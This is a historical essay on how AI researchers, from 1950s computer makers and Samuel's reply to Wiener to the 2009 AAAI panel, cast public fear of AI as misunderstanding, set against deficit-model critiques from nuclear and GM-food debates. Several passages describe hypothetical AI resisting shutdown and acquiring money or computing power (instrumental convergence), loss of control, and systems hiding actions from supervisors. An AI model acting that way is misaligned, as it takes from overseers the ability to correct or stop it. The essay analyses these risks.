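# When AI Researchers Treated Risk as a Public Misunderstanding, and What Followed

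## The claim that public concern about AI is a misunderstanding

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have been responding to public fears about their machines since around 1950, when the first electronic computers reached the newspapers. They have repeatedly said that people are afraid because films, journalists, futurists or ignorance have misled them, and that the solution is to explain the technology better. In 2009, this view was taken by a panel of leading researchers convened by the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* a suggestion to tell outsiders about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" they feared. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies that build the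 most advanced AI signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI development might soon outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the means to slow it.

The two documents are not exact opposites. The panel also wanted more research into how complex systems behave, and the employees wanted the ability to slow down, which is a smaller request than an immediate slowdown. The later statement also doesn't prove that the panel's reassurance was unreasonable in 2009, when no AI system could write a working program from a request in plain English. Still, both documents came from people who make AI, and their message to the public had changed a great deal.

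This report uses "misperception claim" to mean the reassuring view that concern about AI comes mainly from public misunderstanding and not from a real hazard in the technology.

### Four statements that travel together

People who make the misperception claim usually assert several things at once:

1. The public is wrong about what AI can do now.
2. The public is wrong about what AI could do later.
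3. The hazard is small.
4. The right response is communication and not research.

Claims about present AI, later AI, the size of a hazard and the value of research each need their own evidence. To find out whether people are wrong about present AI, researchers can test the systems and ask people what they believe. A statement about later AI is a forecast, which nobody could check in 1955 or 2009. The size of a hazard depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, so a small chance of an enormous harm may still be a serious hazard. Whether to fund research depends on what it could achieve and how long it would take. Someone who thinks a danger is unlikely and decades away can consistently want a few people to start work on it now.

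People can misunderstand what an AI can do and still be harmed by it. Suppose a hospital uses a program to decide which patients get extra care. Some patients who have watched a lot of science fiction believe the program dislikes them. They are wrong, because it only calculates a score from their records. But the engineers trained it to predict how much each patient will cost, assuming that sicker people cost more. People who rarely manage to see a doctor cost little however ill they are, so the program passes over some of the sickest patients, including some who believe it dislikes them. Explaining to them that software has no feelings would be accurate, but it would not get them the extra care.

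The program's fault is a technical hazard, a way the system itself, as designed or trained, could cause harm. The fault exists regardless of where the patients got their fear. A person who fears AI because of *The Terminator* has a bad reason for the fear, but people often hold true beliefs for bad reasons.

People also confuse present and future AI when they talk about it. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave survey study, warns that people who say they worry about AI making decisions may be picturing an autonomous general intelligence, while the systems in wide use are statistical models. In that case, an expert who replies that today's systems can't do what they imagine is correct but hasn't answered their question, which was about the future.

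### The terms of the dispute

Much of the argument about future AI concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers whether AGI was inevitable but left each respondent to interpret the term. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. An intelligence explosion is one hypothetical way of reaching superintelligence quickly, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones again.

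Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. A capable system with a badly chosen goal would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even if it were not conscious and hated no one, because it could not achieve its goal while switched off. Systems with many other goals would have the same reason, as well as reasons to take other useful steps such as acquiring money or computing power, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence. Some of them think loss of control could amount to an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future.

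AI safety research is technical work on making AI systems behave as intended and remain under human control. It includes working out why a hospital's program overlooks sick people and testing whether a system will hide its actions from the people supervising it.

AI winters, periods when funding and interest in AI collapsed after expectations were disappointed, help to explain the researchers' tone. One occurred in the 1970s and another began in the late 1980s. AI researchers had therefore seen how hype (claims about AI's abilities that exceed the evidence) could hurt their field, and had some reason to distrust any dramatic forecast about AI, whether of paradise or catastrophe.

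### The deficit model

AI researchers were not the first to blame public ignorance. Sociologists of science use the term "deficit model" for the underlying assumption that people distrust a technology because they lack knowledge of it. *Constructing the public in public perceptions research*, which surveys the idea, describes education as the solution under this model.

In *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, the sociologist Brian Wynne (2006) traces the first explicit versions of this kind of claim to the fight over nuclear power in the 1970s. By his account, scientists began to separate "objective" risk, which they could calculate, from "perceived" risk, which frightened people. They calculated that the radiation a nuclear plant routinely releases endangers health less than driving or cycling does, and concluded that opponents of nuclear power had got the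 risk wrong.

Wynne objects that the calculation counted deaths from routine emissions but left out the storage of waste over very long periods, uranium mining, the spread of nuclear weapons and the effects on civil liberties, all of which opponents had raised. A woman who opposes a reactor because its plutonium might end up in a bomb is raising a different concern, not making a mistake about routine emissions.

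The pattern recurred in the 1990s with genetically modified (GM) food. Surveys found that more than 30% of Europeans appeared to believe that only GM tomatoes contain genes. Every tomato contains genes, and many scientists thought this misunderstanding explained why Europeans opposed GM crops. Wynne and other critics accept that such gaps in knowledge exist but deny that they explain the opposition. Wynne reports that people in open-ended interviews worried mostly about effects nobody had predicted, and typically did not ask for a ban. They wanted the authorities to admit that surprises were possible and to say who would deal with them. They also wanted some say in what the technology was for.

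British institutions came to agree with the critics, at least officially. A House of Lords committee rejected the deficit model in 2000 and recommended dialogue with the public. Wynne argues that scientists then brought the model back in new forms, now saying that the public lacked trust, an understanding that science cannot offer certainty, or an appreciation of the benefits. Robert May, the government's chief scientific adviser, complained of an "erroneous expectation" that life could be free of risk. Wynne calls the supposed demand for zero risk "largely evidence-free".

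His best-known case concerns sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England. In May 1986 thunderstorms dropped radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl reactor accident on the hills there. Wynne, who interviewed the farmers, writes in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* that scientists and politicians at first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep. Scientists said the ban would last about three weeks, but it became indefinite, and some 150 farms were still under restriction when he published his account in 1992.

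The scientists had relied on a model of alkaline clay soils, which hold caesium so that plants can't absorb it. In the acid peat of the Cumbrian hills, the caesium stayed mobile, passed through the roots into the grass, and contaminated the lambs again. More education in the science of the day would have taught the farmers the wrong model. The farmers also knew things that the scientists had not thought to ask about. When researchers fenced sheep into small plots to test a mineral that might bind the caesium, farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition in enclosures and that this would ruin the experiment. The researchers went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason.

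This is one case, and it is famous because the reassurance failed, so we cannot use it to estimate how often experts who reassure the public are wrong. It does show that they can go wrong by applying a well-tested model to conditions it was never tested on. That possibility matters for any technology whose later versions may differ from the ones its makers have studied.

Nerlich (2017), in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, looked for the evidence behind the deficit model and had trouble finding any. Wynne had coined the term for a workshop in May 1988, and he and a colleague illustrated the attitude with a passage from a book on energy by J. H. Fremlin, who blamed fear of nuclear power on "ignorance fed with well-meant misinformation by ill-informed media". That passage fits the term, but critics usually cite Bodmer (1985), *The public understanding of science*, a report that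 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, had endorsed. Nerlich found little of the attitude there. The report did claim that a better understanding of science would improve public decisions, though "not because the 'right' decisions would then be made".

Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007) similarly think the critics correctly identified a common-sense belief among experts but wrongly treated survey research as part of the same mistake. Researchers use surveys to find out whether people who know more about a technology worry less about it. So anyone who accuses AI researchers of holding the deficit model should be able to quote them, and should also consider the survey evidence on knowledge and concern, because the deficit model will sometimes be right.

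### How experts and lay people judge risk

A separate line of research asked why experts and the public rate the same hazards so differently. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to read the answer from accident statistics. He assumed that the risks a society has long tolerated show what it finds acceptable. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, summarise what he found. People seemed to accept voluntary risks, such as those of a dangerous sport, at about 1,000 times the level of risks that others imposed on them. Acceptable risk (R) also seemed to rise with roughly the third power of the benefit (B):

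R ∝ B³

If this were right, people would put up with eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

Otway and Cohen fitted curves to Starr's data and got different numbers. For voluntary activities the exponent was 1.8, so doubling the benefit meant accepting about three and a half times the risk. For involuntary activities it was about six, so doubling the benefit meant accepting about 64 times the risk. The involuntary curve had rested on four data points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because he had no figure for its benefit. The two new curves also crossed, so there was no fixed ratio of 1,000 between them. Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and personal control played an important part in which risks people accept, but they didn't believe anyone could quantify it this way.

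Psychologists studied this more directly by asking people to judge risks. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviewed a decade of such studies. Experts' judgments of risk followed estimates of annual deaths. Lay people could estimate annual deaths tolerably well when asked, but their judgments of risk also depended on whether a hazard was new and poorly understood, whether it could kill many people at once, and whether those exposed had any control over it. Nuclear power scored badly on all three, though it killed few people in a normal year. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what to count as risk, and better information about deaths would not have resolved it.

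None of this makes the public right, since people can dread a machine that nobody will ever be able to build. But AI researchers are in a weaker position than nuclear engineers were. The engineers could at least count the deaths from routine emissions, while there are no yearly figures for loss of control. An AI researcher who calls loss of control unlikely is making a judgment about future machines, and the public has to ask what arguments support it.

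### Who made the claim, and when

The claim that the public misunderstands AI carries most weight when AI researchers or their professional bodies make it, because listeners assume they know the subject. Companies and governments are relevant here when they repeat or use the claim. A researcher, however, may know precisely what current systems can do and have spent very little time on how later ones might fail. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that 63% of them were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of catastrophe.) The paper quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who draws a comparison with programming: "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert".

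The claim has had four main periods, and the supposed source of the fear changes from one to the next.

| Period | Who offered reassurance | Where they said the fear came from | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–65 | Computer makers and programmers | Press talk of "giant brains", and robot stories | Explaining that a computer does only what its program tells it to do |
| 2008–09 | The AAAI panel | Science fiction and futurists | Outreach about the low likelihood of radical outcomes, with some further research |
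| 2014–18 | AI researchers answering Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others | Films, and famous people outside the field | Pointing to what most experts believed |
| 2023–26 | Researchers who rejected warnings of human extinction | Hype, and the AI companies that gain from it | Turning attention to harms already under way |

Judging all four by what AI can do in 2026 would be unfair. A programmer in 1955 had written or read every instruction in his machine and could say with confidence that it would not rebel. He had much less evidence when he said the same about later machines.

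## Computer makers and programmers answer fears of thinking machines, 1948 to 1965

By the time businesses began buying electronic computers in the early 1950s, the press was already calling them brains. Journalists took up the comparison from Edmund Berkeley, a computer consultant who had published a popular book, *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think*, in 1949. Ensmenger (2010) quotes some examples in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*. *Time* ran a cover story on a Harvard computer in 1950 and asked, "Can Man Build a Superman?" A few years later, *Collier's* asked whether a mechanical brain could replace the reader, and *Fortune* concluded that one could probably replace office workers.

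Computer makers had encouraged this. Wallace Eckert was the chief architect of the first computer at IBM's Manhattan headquarters, installed in 1948. He boasted that it could calculate the moon's position at six-hour intervals for the next century in under two years, a job that would take almost 55 years by hand. Consultants told executives that computers would outperform people at a range of office tasks.

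Office workers feared that computers would take their jobs. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes the research of the historian Charles Yood, who found boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases on the subject in IBM's archives. Before buying a computer, a company typically sent in efficiency experts to look for work it could automate, and employees had to explain the dull parts of their jobs to these experts. Managers promised that nobody would be fired, but employees didn't believe them because, as Yood puts it, "All the signs suggested otherwise."

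The managers were mostly right about dismissals. In 1961 the Bureau of Labor Statistics looked at 20 companies where a large computer had affected 2,800 employees, and found that the companies had laid off nine of them, about one in 300. Yood thinks the figure makes the companies look better than they were, since some moved people to other departments and waited for women to leave when they married or became pregnant. A clerk who was unlikely to be fired could therefore still be right that her job was disappearing. Ensmenger adds that most of the resistance to computers came from managers, who saw the machines changing their own work. Like the clerks, they could worry about computers without believing that the machines had minds.

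It is harder to say how many people did believe it. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that people viewed AI machines with suspicion, and quotes a comic poem from 1961 in which thinking machines outwit their masters. Hong's evidence comes from books, films and social critics. It shows what writers thought would interest their readers, which is only weak evidence of what the public believed.

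From the early 1950s, according to Ensmenger, IBM tried to reassure the public that computers were not about "to take over the world's affairs from the human inhabitants". The company helped to sponsor *Desk Set*, a 1957 romantic comedy in which Spencer Tracy brings a computer into Katharine Hepburn's reference library, and lent the equipment and operators. The librarians suspect that he has come to replace them. The computer turns out to be limited. When a technician mistakenly asks it about the island of "Curfew" instead of Corfu, it malfunctions and has to be fixed with a hairpin. Ensmenger points out that the film also mentions a second computer, in the payroll department, and that nobody asks what happened to the payroll clerks.

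### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he gave a lecture in Chicago, which the journal *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener (1960) also complained that the public misunderstood machines, but he thought the public was too calm. He wrote that people assumed a machine could produce only what someone had put into it, and so concluded that its makers could always step in and change its course. Wiener wanted his readers to reject this attitude "in its entirety".

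Wiener's argument starts with checkers. A simple program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as the pieces gained and the freedom of its own pieces to move, each multiplied by a weight that the programmer has chosen. A learning program also stops from time to time to go over its past games, works out which weights would have best fitted the games that were won, and plays on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could beat the people who had programmed them.

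Wiener then granted that people can, in principle, understand anything a machine does. But understanding takes time, and a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone has worked out how it was doing it. A working off switch is not enough either, because the operator has to know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who falls over because his body doesn't tell him what position he is in.

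This is dangerous because people state their purposes badly. An owner who programs his bottle factory for maximum output may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles nobody wants, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would also help to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that won on points but destroyed the country. Wiener concluded that if we can't interrupt a machine in time, we had better be sure that we have given it the purpose we really want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

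That argument does not depend on machines wanting anything, but Wiener obscured this by comparing intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman owners, and by citing Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist who had imagined machines taking control of mankind. A reader could easily think he was predicting a revolt. He had used such language before, in a 1949 essay for the *New York Times* that the paper never ran. In a passage that Vice reprints, he warned that every degree of independence we give a learning machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes".

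### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known learning program for checkers, published his answer in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the passages reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer has specified. To think otherwise, he said, one must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

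Newspapers reported the reply. *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, a Freethink article unsympathetic to Wiener, reproduces a 1960 newspaper page with a headline stating that IBM's experts saw no threat of electronic brains taking over the world.

Samuel had a good answer to the fear that a computer would develop hostile intentions of its own, but it is a much weaker answer to the bottle factory example. The owner wants maximum output and enters that goal himself. The machine's continued production after the customers have gone is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, since it follows from the owner's goal by rules the owner approved. Nothing came out of the machine that had not been put in, yet the owner is still bankrupt. Samuel argued that the machine's instructions come from people, but to answer Wiener he also needed to show that programmers can foresee what will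 follow from those instructions, or that they will notice a problem in time and be able to stop the machine.

Samuel's reply to Wiener was more convincing about the machines of 1960 than about machines in general. No learning program was running a factory or a missile base, and Wiener's disasters were all hypothetical. Someone who worked with these programs every day had reason to be irritated by talk of genies, especially from a famous scientist whose warnings reached the newspapers. But Samuel stated his reply as a truth about all machines, including those nobody had built yet.

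### The checkers program

Samuel's own checkers program was the best test available of his claim that nothing comes out that has not gone in. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature for *Fortune* magazine, explains how it worked. Samuel gave the computer a model of the board and had it look ahead, as a person does, through possible moves, replies and counter-replies. A game of checkers offers some 10⁴⁰ choices, too many for the computer to examine, so he added two learning routines. One stored past positions and how they had turned out, and the other improved the way the program judged a position.

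A made-up example shows what the second kind of learning does. Suppose a program looks at only two things, the change in its lead in pieces and the change in the number of moves open to it:

score = w₁ × (pieces) + w₂ × (moves)

Move A wins a piece but leaves the program with three fewer available moves. Move B wins nothing but gives it one more. If the programmer starts with a weight of w₁ = 5 for pieces and w₂ = 1 for available moves, move A scores 5 − 3 = 2 and move B scores 1, so the program chooses A. After many games, the program lowers w₁ to 3. Move A now scores 0 and move B still scores 1, so the program chooses B. Although the programmer wrote all the code, he would have predicted the wrong move unless he had worked through the same games and calculations.

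The programmer "put in" the new weight only in the sense that he put in the rule for revising the weights. He did not know beforehand what the revised weights would be. Samuel was right that the program could not have learned without a procedure for learning. But people used "nothing comes out that has not gone in" to reassure the public that programmers would know what their machines were going to do, and that does not follow from Samuel's point.

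Burck reports that by 1964 the program "consistently beats him". Samuel denied that this made the computer superior to man. He said it won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it carry out in a few seconds "a detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years. He meant this to make the machine seem less impressive, and perhaps it does if the question is whether the machine has imagination. But Wiener's question was whether people could follow what a machine was doing in time to stop it, and the difference in speed that Samuel described is a fair description of that problem.

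The program's victory over its author should still be discounted somewhat. *Artificial Intelligence an Introduction for the Inquisitive Reader* rates Samuel as a below-average player who had to consult experts about strategy. Wiener himself noted that the checkers machines were clumsy in the endgame because they used the same strategy on a nearly empty board as on a full one. And a program that can only play checkers can't hurt anyone. But the program did establish that a machine can be better at a task than its programmer.

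### The uses of a slogan

The idea that a computer does only what people tell it to goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote about a planned mechanical computer in the 1840s. By 1962 the British statistician I. J. Good was treating it as a cliché that served a purpose. For companies selling computers, that purpose was presumably to reassure customers.

The claim is appealing partly because it can be read in two ways. It can mean that the machine carries out the instructions in its program, which is true, or that the machine does what its programmers expected and wanted, which programmers know is not always true. Wiener had started from the first meaning in his 1949 essay and drawn the opposite conclusion. In a line that Freethink quotes, he wrote that the machines would do what we asked and "not what we ought to ask them to do".

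In a magazine feature that included an interview with Wiener, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, the MIT computer scientist Robert Fano made a related comparison, likening the computer to a knife, which can be a tool for eating or a weapon depending on who holds it. This puts the blame for harm on the user, which is sensible for a payroll machine. But a knife doesn't change its own technique with use, and the dispute was about whether learning machines would stay as simple as knives.

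People trying to build intelligent machines had a different problem with the public. If computers were as stupid as IBM's publicity implied, there was little reason to pay for research on making them intelligent. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a think tank set up by the US Air Force, took up this problem in *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*. JF Ptak Science Books (2011) dates the paper to 30 September 1960, two weeks after Samuel's reply, and a collection of AI papers reprinted it in 1963. Armer's stated aim was to improve the climate for research on machine intelligence, and he asked sceptics for tolerance more than for agreement. He classified negative attitudes towards the idea, tried to answer some of the sceptics' arguments, and claimed that such attitudes inhibited research.

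IBM's salesmen calmed customers by denying that a computer could think, while Armer wanted people to stop being so sure that it couldn't, so that researchers could find out. Yet both treated the public's attitude as the obstacle, in the manner of the deficit model, and both had something to gain from changing it. Researchers who believed in thinking machines did not necessarily share Wiener's worry. J. C. Shaw, who wrote one of the first AI programs at RAND with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, told an interviewer in 1975 that he had not seen AI as "the threat continually written about in science fiction" but as a way of tackling problems that were too loosely defined for the mathematical methods of the day. The remark appears in *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years* (Mirowski, 2003).

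Armer's claim that hostile attitudes inhibited research is a factual one, and the best-known case in its favour is IBM.

### IBM's retreat from AI research

In the late 1950s IBM was one of the most promising places in the world to do AI. One of its engineers, Nathaniel Rochester, helped organise the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. He oversaw Samuel's checkers program, Alex Bernstein's chess program and Herbert Gelernter's program for proving geometry theorems. John McCarthy, another Dartmouth organiser, later recalled that IBM had looked like "a good bet to pursue artificial intelligence research vigorously". The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American computing research, quotes him and reports that the company's interest cooled.

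The usual explanation comes from *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck's 1979 history of AI, which is based on interviews. *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from National Chengchi University in Taiwan, quotes the passage at length. Stockholders had challenged IBM's president, Thomas Watson Jr., to explain "the money being wasted on playing games", and sales executives grew nervous that the machines would "prove so psychologically threatening that customers would refuse to buy them". They decided on a hard-sell campaign presenting the computer as "nothing more than a quick moron", with Lovelace's dictum as a sort of slogan. The article, citing Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of the field, adds that Watson had had enough and that IBM suspended its AI projects.

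McCorduck describes two different complaints. The sales executives worried that customers were afraid of the machines. The stockholders thought the company was wasting money on games, which does not suggest that they feared the technology. If Watson acted because of the stockholders, public fear of thinking machines had little to do with his decision.

Later writers have embellished the story. The Four Hundred, a trade newsletter, claimed in 2014 that the Dartmouth workshop brought the words "artificial intelligence" to public attention, that orders for the IBM 701 "dried up", and that the company announced it would suspend AI research. The newsletter gives no source. It would also be odd for customers to have still been ordering the 701 after 1956, because by then IBM had a newer model, the 704, which Bernstein and Gelernter were using for their AI work.

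The National Research Council's account doesn't fit well with the story that IBM cut AI research to calm its customers. It mentions an internal IBM report of about 1960 that strongly opposed broad support for AI, and gives no reason. It also states that work on checkers and chess continued. The game-playing programs were the ones that had made the newspapers and supposedly scared customers, so a company trying to calm them would presumably have cut those programs first.

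A smaller problem with NCCU's article is its claim that Samuel left for Europe to join IBM's competitors once the projects stopped. In October 1964 Burck described him as a consultant to IBM's director of research, so he had evidently not been driven out by then.

McCorduck may have heard the story from someone who was there, since the Chessprogramming wiki notes that she interviewed Bernstein. That would make it more reliable than gossip, though Bernstein may have known less about Watson's dealings with the sales department than about his own project. The quoted passage doesn't date the stockholders' meeting or name any sales executive. Mirowski, an economist and historian, calls her book personal, impressionistic and too close to the AI group at Carnegie Mellon University, where she had friends. He is criticizing her method in general, and does not discuss IBM. The National Research Council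 complains that most histories of AI rely on interviews and published papers and that few use the original records, a criticism that partly applies to its own account.

Other explanations are at least as plausible. AI had produced nothing that IBM could sell. According to Penn State, it was clear by the late 1950s that computers had not delivered the quick gains in office productivity that salesmen had promised, and most automation was of simple jobs like payroll. An IBM manager could have decided for that reason alone to spend the money on faster payroll machines, without considering public opinion of electronic brains. Simon later recalled that some early uses of AI in business management were never followed up, and that AI and operations research, the mathematical study of management decisions, developed separately after about 1960. From 1962 the Pentagon's research agency also funded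 AI at levels far above anything earlier. That funding came too late to explain the 1960 report, but it may help explain why the universities kept the lead.

IBM's interest cooled around 1960, and its sales force very probably used the slogan, since Ensmenger and Yood both describe an industry publicity campaign of the same kind. The AI projects can't have prompted that campaign, because Ensmenger dates its start to the early 1950s, before the field had a name. Customers' fear plausibly caused the retreat, but nobody has shown that it did. The 1960 report or the minutes of the stockholders' meeting would be better evidence than another retelling.

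Such denials continued into the 1990s. IBM's own history, *The games that helped AI evolve*, reports that the leaders of its backgammon and chess teams were adamant that their programs did not "think" in the human sense.

### The argument in *Fortune*

Burck's long feature in *Fortune*, which had earlier promised its readers office robots, was probably the fullest statement of the reassuring case for a business audience. Burck named three fears: that computers would cause mass unemployment, that they would become intelligent enough to reduce people to an inferior role, and that people would hand over important decisions to them. He said he had dealt with the first in an earlier article. On the second he relied heavily on Samuel, whom he placed near the centre of opinion in the field.

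Samuel expected learning machines to be common within relatively few years. He said that people would write programs that modified their own rules, programmed other machines, and even designed and built more powerful ones. A year later Good would call a runaway version of this process an "intelligence explosion". Samuel thought it was safe, because a machine could do none of it until people showed it how, which would require them to increase their own understanding first. He concluded that man would stay on top as "the great originator". But Samuel had already written a program that overtook his understanding of checkers, and to do that he had only needed to understand how to make a machine learn.

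He allowed one exception. Someone might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, and it could act independently of people. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. One of his reasons, that nobody knew how the brain's cells connected to one another, was sound for 1964. Burck supported it with an estimate from others that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion (a billion billion dollars), even at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection.

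That figure is wrong by the article's own numbers. Burck gives 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each. The cells would cost $500 million and the connections $10 billion, for a total of $10.5 billion, nearly 100 million times less than he claimed. Even if every cell had 10,000 connections, which he says happens occasionally, the total would be about $1 trillion. For comparison, Ensmenger reports that American firms bought $7 billion worth of computers and related equipment in 1969. The corrected cost would not have made an artificial brain possible in 1964, but the article's most impressive number was an arithmetical mistake, and by overstating the cost it made the article more reassuring.

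AI researchers also disagreed with one another. Newell and Simon told Burck that a computer would one day do practically everything a human brain can do. Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that in 30 years it would be smarter than people in many ways. Burck put them under the heading "The optimistic extremists". He had some grounds for doubting them. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40 for one to beat the champion. Readers were right to discount the enthusiasts' dates, but several pages of the article showed that some serious researchers expected such machines.

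The fear of handing decisions to computers also rested on a technical argument. Ulric Neisser, a psychologist who had worked on pattern recognition at MIT, told Burck that a human decision maker is supposed to do the right thing in unexpected circumstances, while a computer can be relied on only in situations its programmer anticipated. He therefore saw a risk in computers doing only what they were told, though he thought it mattered little in narrow technical work and a great deal in military, economic or moral decisions. David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and the psychologist Arthur Kobler had argued in *Science*, as Wiener had before them, that military systems might react so fast that the people nominally in charge would have no time to judge.

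Burck granted that only fools would ignore these warnings, but told his readers not to worry much about them. The warnings came, he wrote, "not from experience, but from supposition and extrapolation". He argued that a business that let a machine do its thinking would lose out to competitors, and that military experts were already studying the problem of speed. He also took the fact that people had given the warnings as evidence that others would heed them, an argument that could be used to dismiss any published warning.

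## The AAAI panel of 2008–09 and its advice to reassure the public

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of AAAI, the field's main scientific society, put together a panel of 25 people to consider where AI might lead in the long run and what researchers should do about it. Campbell (2009), in the *New Scientist* article *Smart machines*, presented this as a first and wrote that the field had until then treated human-level AI as too remote for serious consideration.

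Horvitz told The New York Times that AAAI would have had to make a statement sooner or later, "given the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009). No accident or invention had prompted the panel. Horvitz was also thinking of enthusiasts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was promising longer lives and great wealth after a "singularity", when machines smarter than people would begin to change the world faster than anyone could follow. Horvitz compared such ideas to the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will take the faithful up to heaven.

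According to AAAI's web page, the panel that Horvitz and Selman chaired was to consider machines that might match or surpass people, respond to concerns about loss of control, and think about guidelines for research. Its report would address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". That wording allowed for some of the anxieties to be right. It also made anxieties the subject of study, so the panel might not discuss a danger that nobody had yet worried about in public.

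The chairs described the members as leading AI researchers. The members included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun, who had built a self-driving car. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, describes a somewhat broader group that included scholars of cognitive science, philosophy and law. Both descriptions are fair, since a few members worked across fields, such as Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist who had written about AI for decades. But Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, noticed that nobody from machine ethics, their own field, had taken part. Kurzweil and Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularised the singularity, had not taken part either, although the panel was going to assess their ideas.

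### Starting from the public's fears

From mid-2008 the members worked by telephone and email in three subgroups. One covered shorter-term disruptive advances and another covered ethics and law. David McAllester, a computer scientist from Chicago, chaired the third, "Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines", which had to deal with the frightening scenarios. The panel then met in private over a weekend in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

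According to Horvitz and Selman, McAllester's group explored the concerns that science fiction had popularised among lay people. The group noted that the public, novelists and futurists tended to "dwell on radical long-term outcomes" and overlook ordinary opportunities and problems. It put Kurzweil's utopia and the films' robot uprisings in the same category, because both involved radical change and often a loss of control. It then reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, and research on rules for autonomous systems, which the chairs likened to Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics.

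Two members of the panel later examined how AI could fail, a question that doesn't depend on what films the public has seen. In *Rise of Concerns about AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) listed five kinds of risk: programming errors, cyberattacks, badly phrased instructions, confused handovers between people and machines, and economic disruption. To illustrate badly phrased instructions, they imagined telling a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would drive at 125 mph. They added that many stories about out-of-control superintelligence are variations on this problem.

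This example makes the same point as Wiener's bottle factory, using a car. Dietterich and Horvitz started from a mundane failure and reached superintelligence in a few sentences, without having to discuss *The Terminator*. Nothing in the example depends on a discovery made after 2009, and the panel may well have discussed such cases. Horvitz (2014) wrote in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, the founding memo for a successor project, that the panel had studied how to keep autonomous systems within safe limits. But loss of control first appears in the public report as something people fear because of novels and films.

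### The two halves of the report

The chairs published an interim report in August 2009. It recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. McAllester's group suggested telling people that these outcomes were unlikely and sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". The group also wanted to educate outsiders about AI's benefits and focus attention on problems that researchers could act on sooner.

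The same group that recommended reassuring the public also supported research on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", which people now call AI safety research. To verify a system is to establish that it will stay within certain limits whatever happens to it. For a simple machine, an engineer can check every case. A traffic light with ten on-off sensors has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of inputs, and a computer can run through them all in an instant. But a camera with only 1,000 black-or-white pixels can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different images, a number with 302 digits. Nobody can test a system on all of those, so researchers need some other way to show that it won't do something terrible when given an unfamiliar one.

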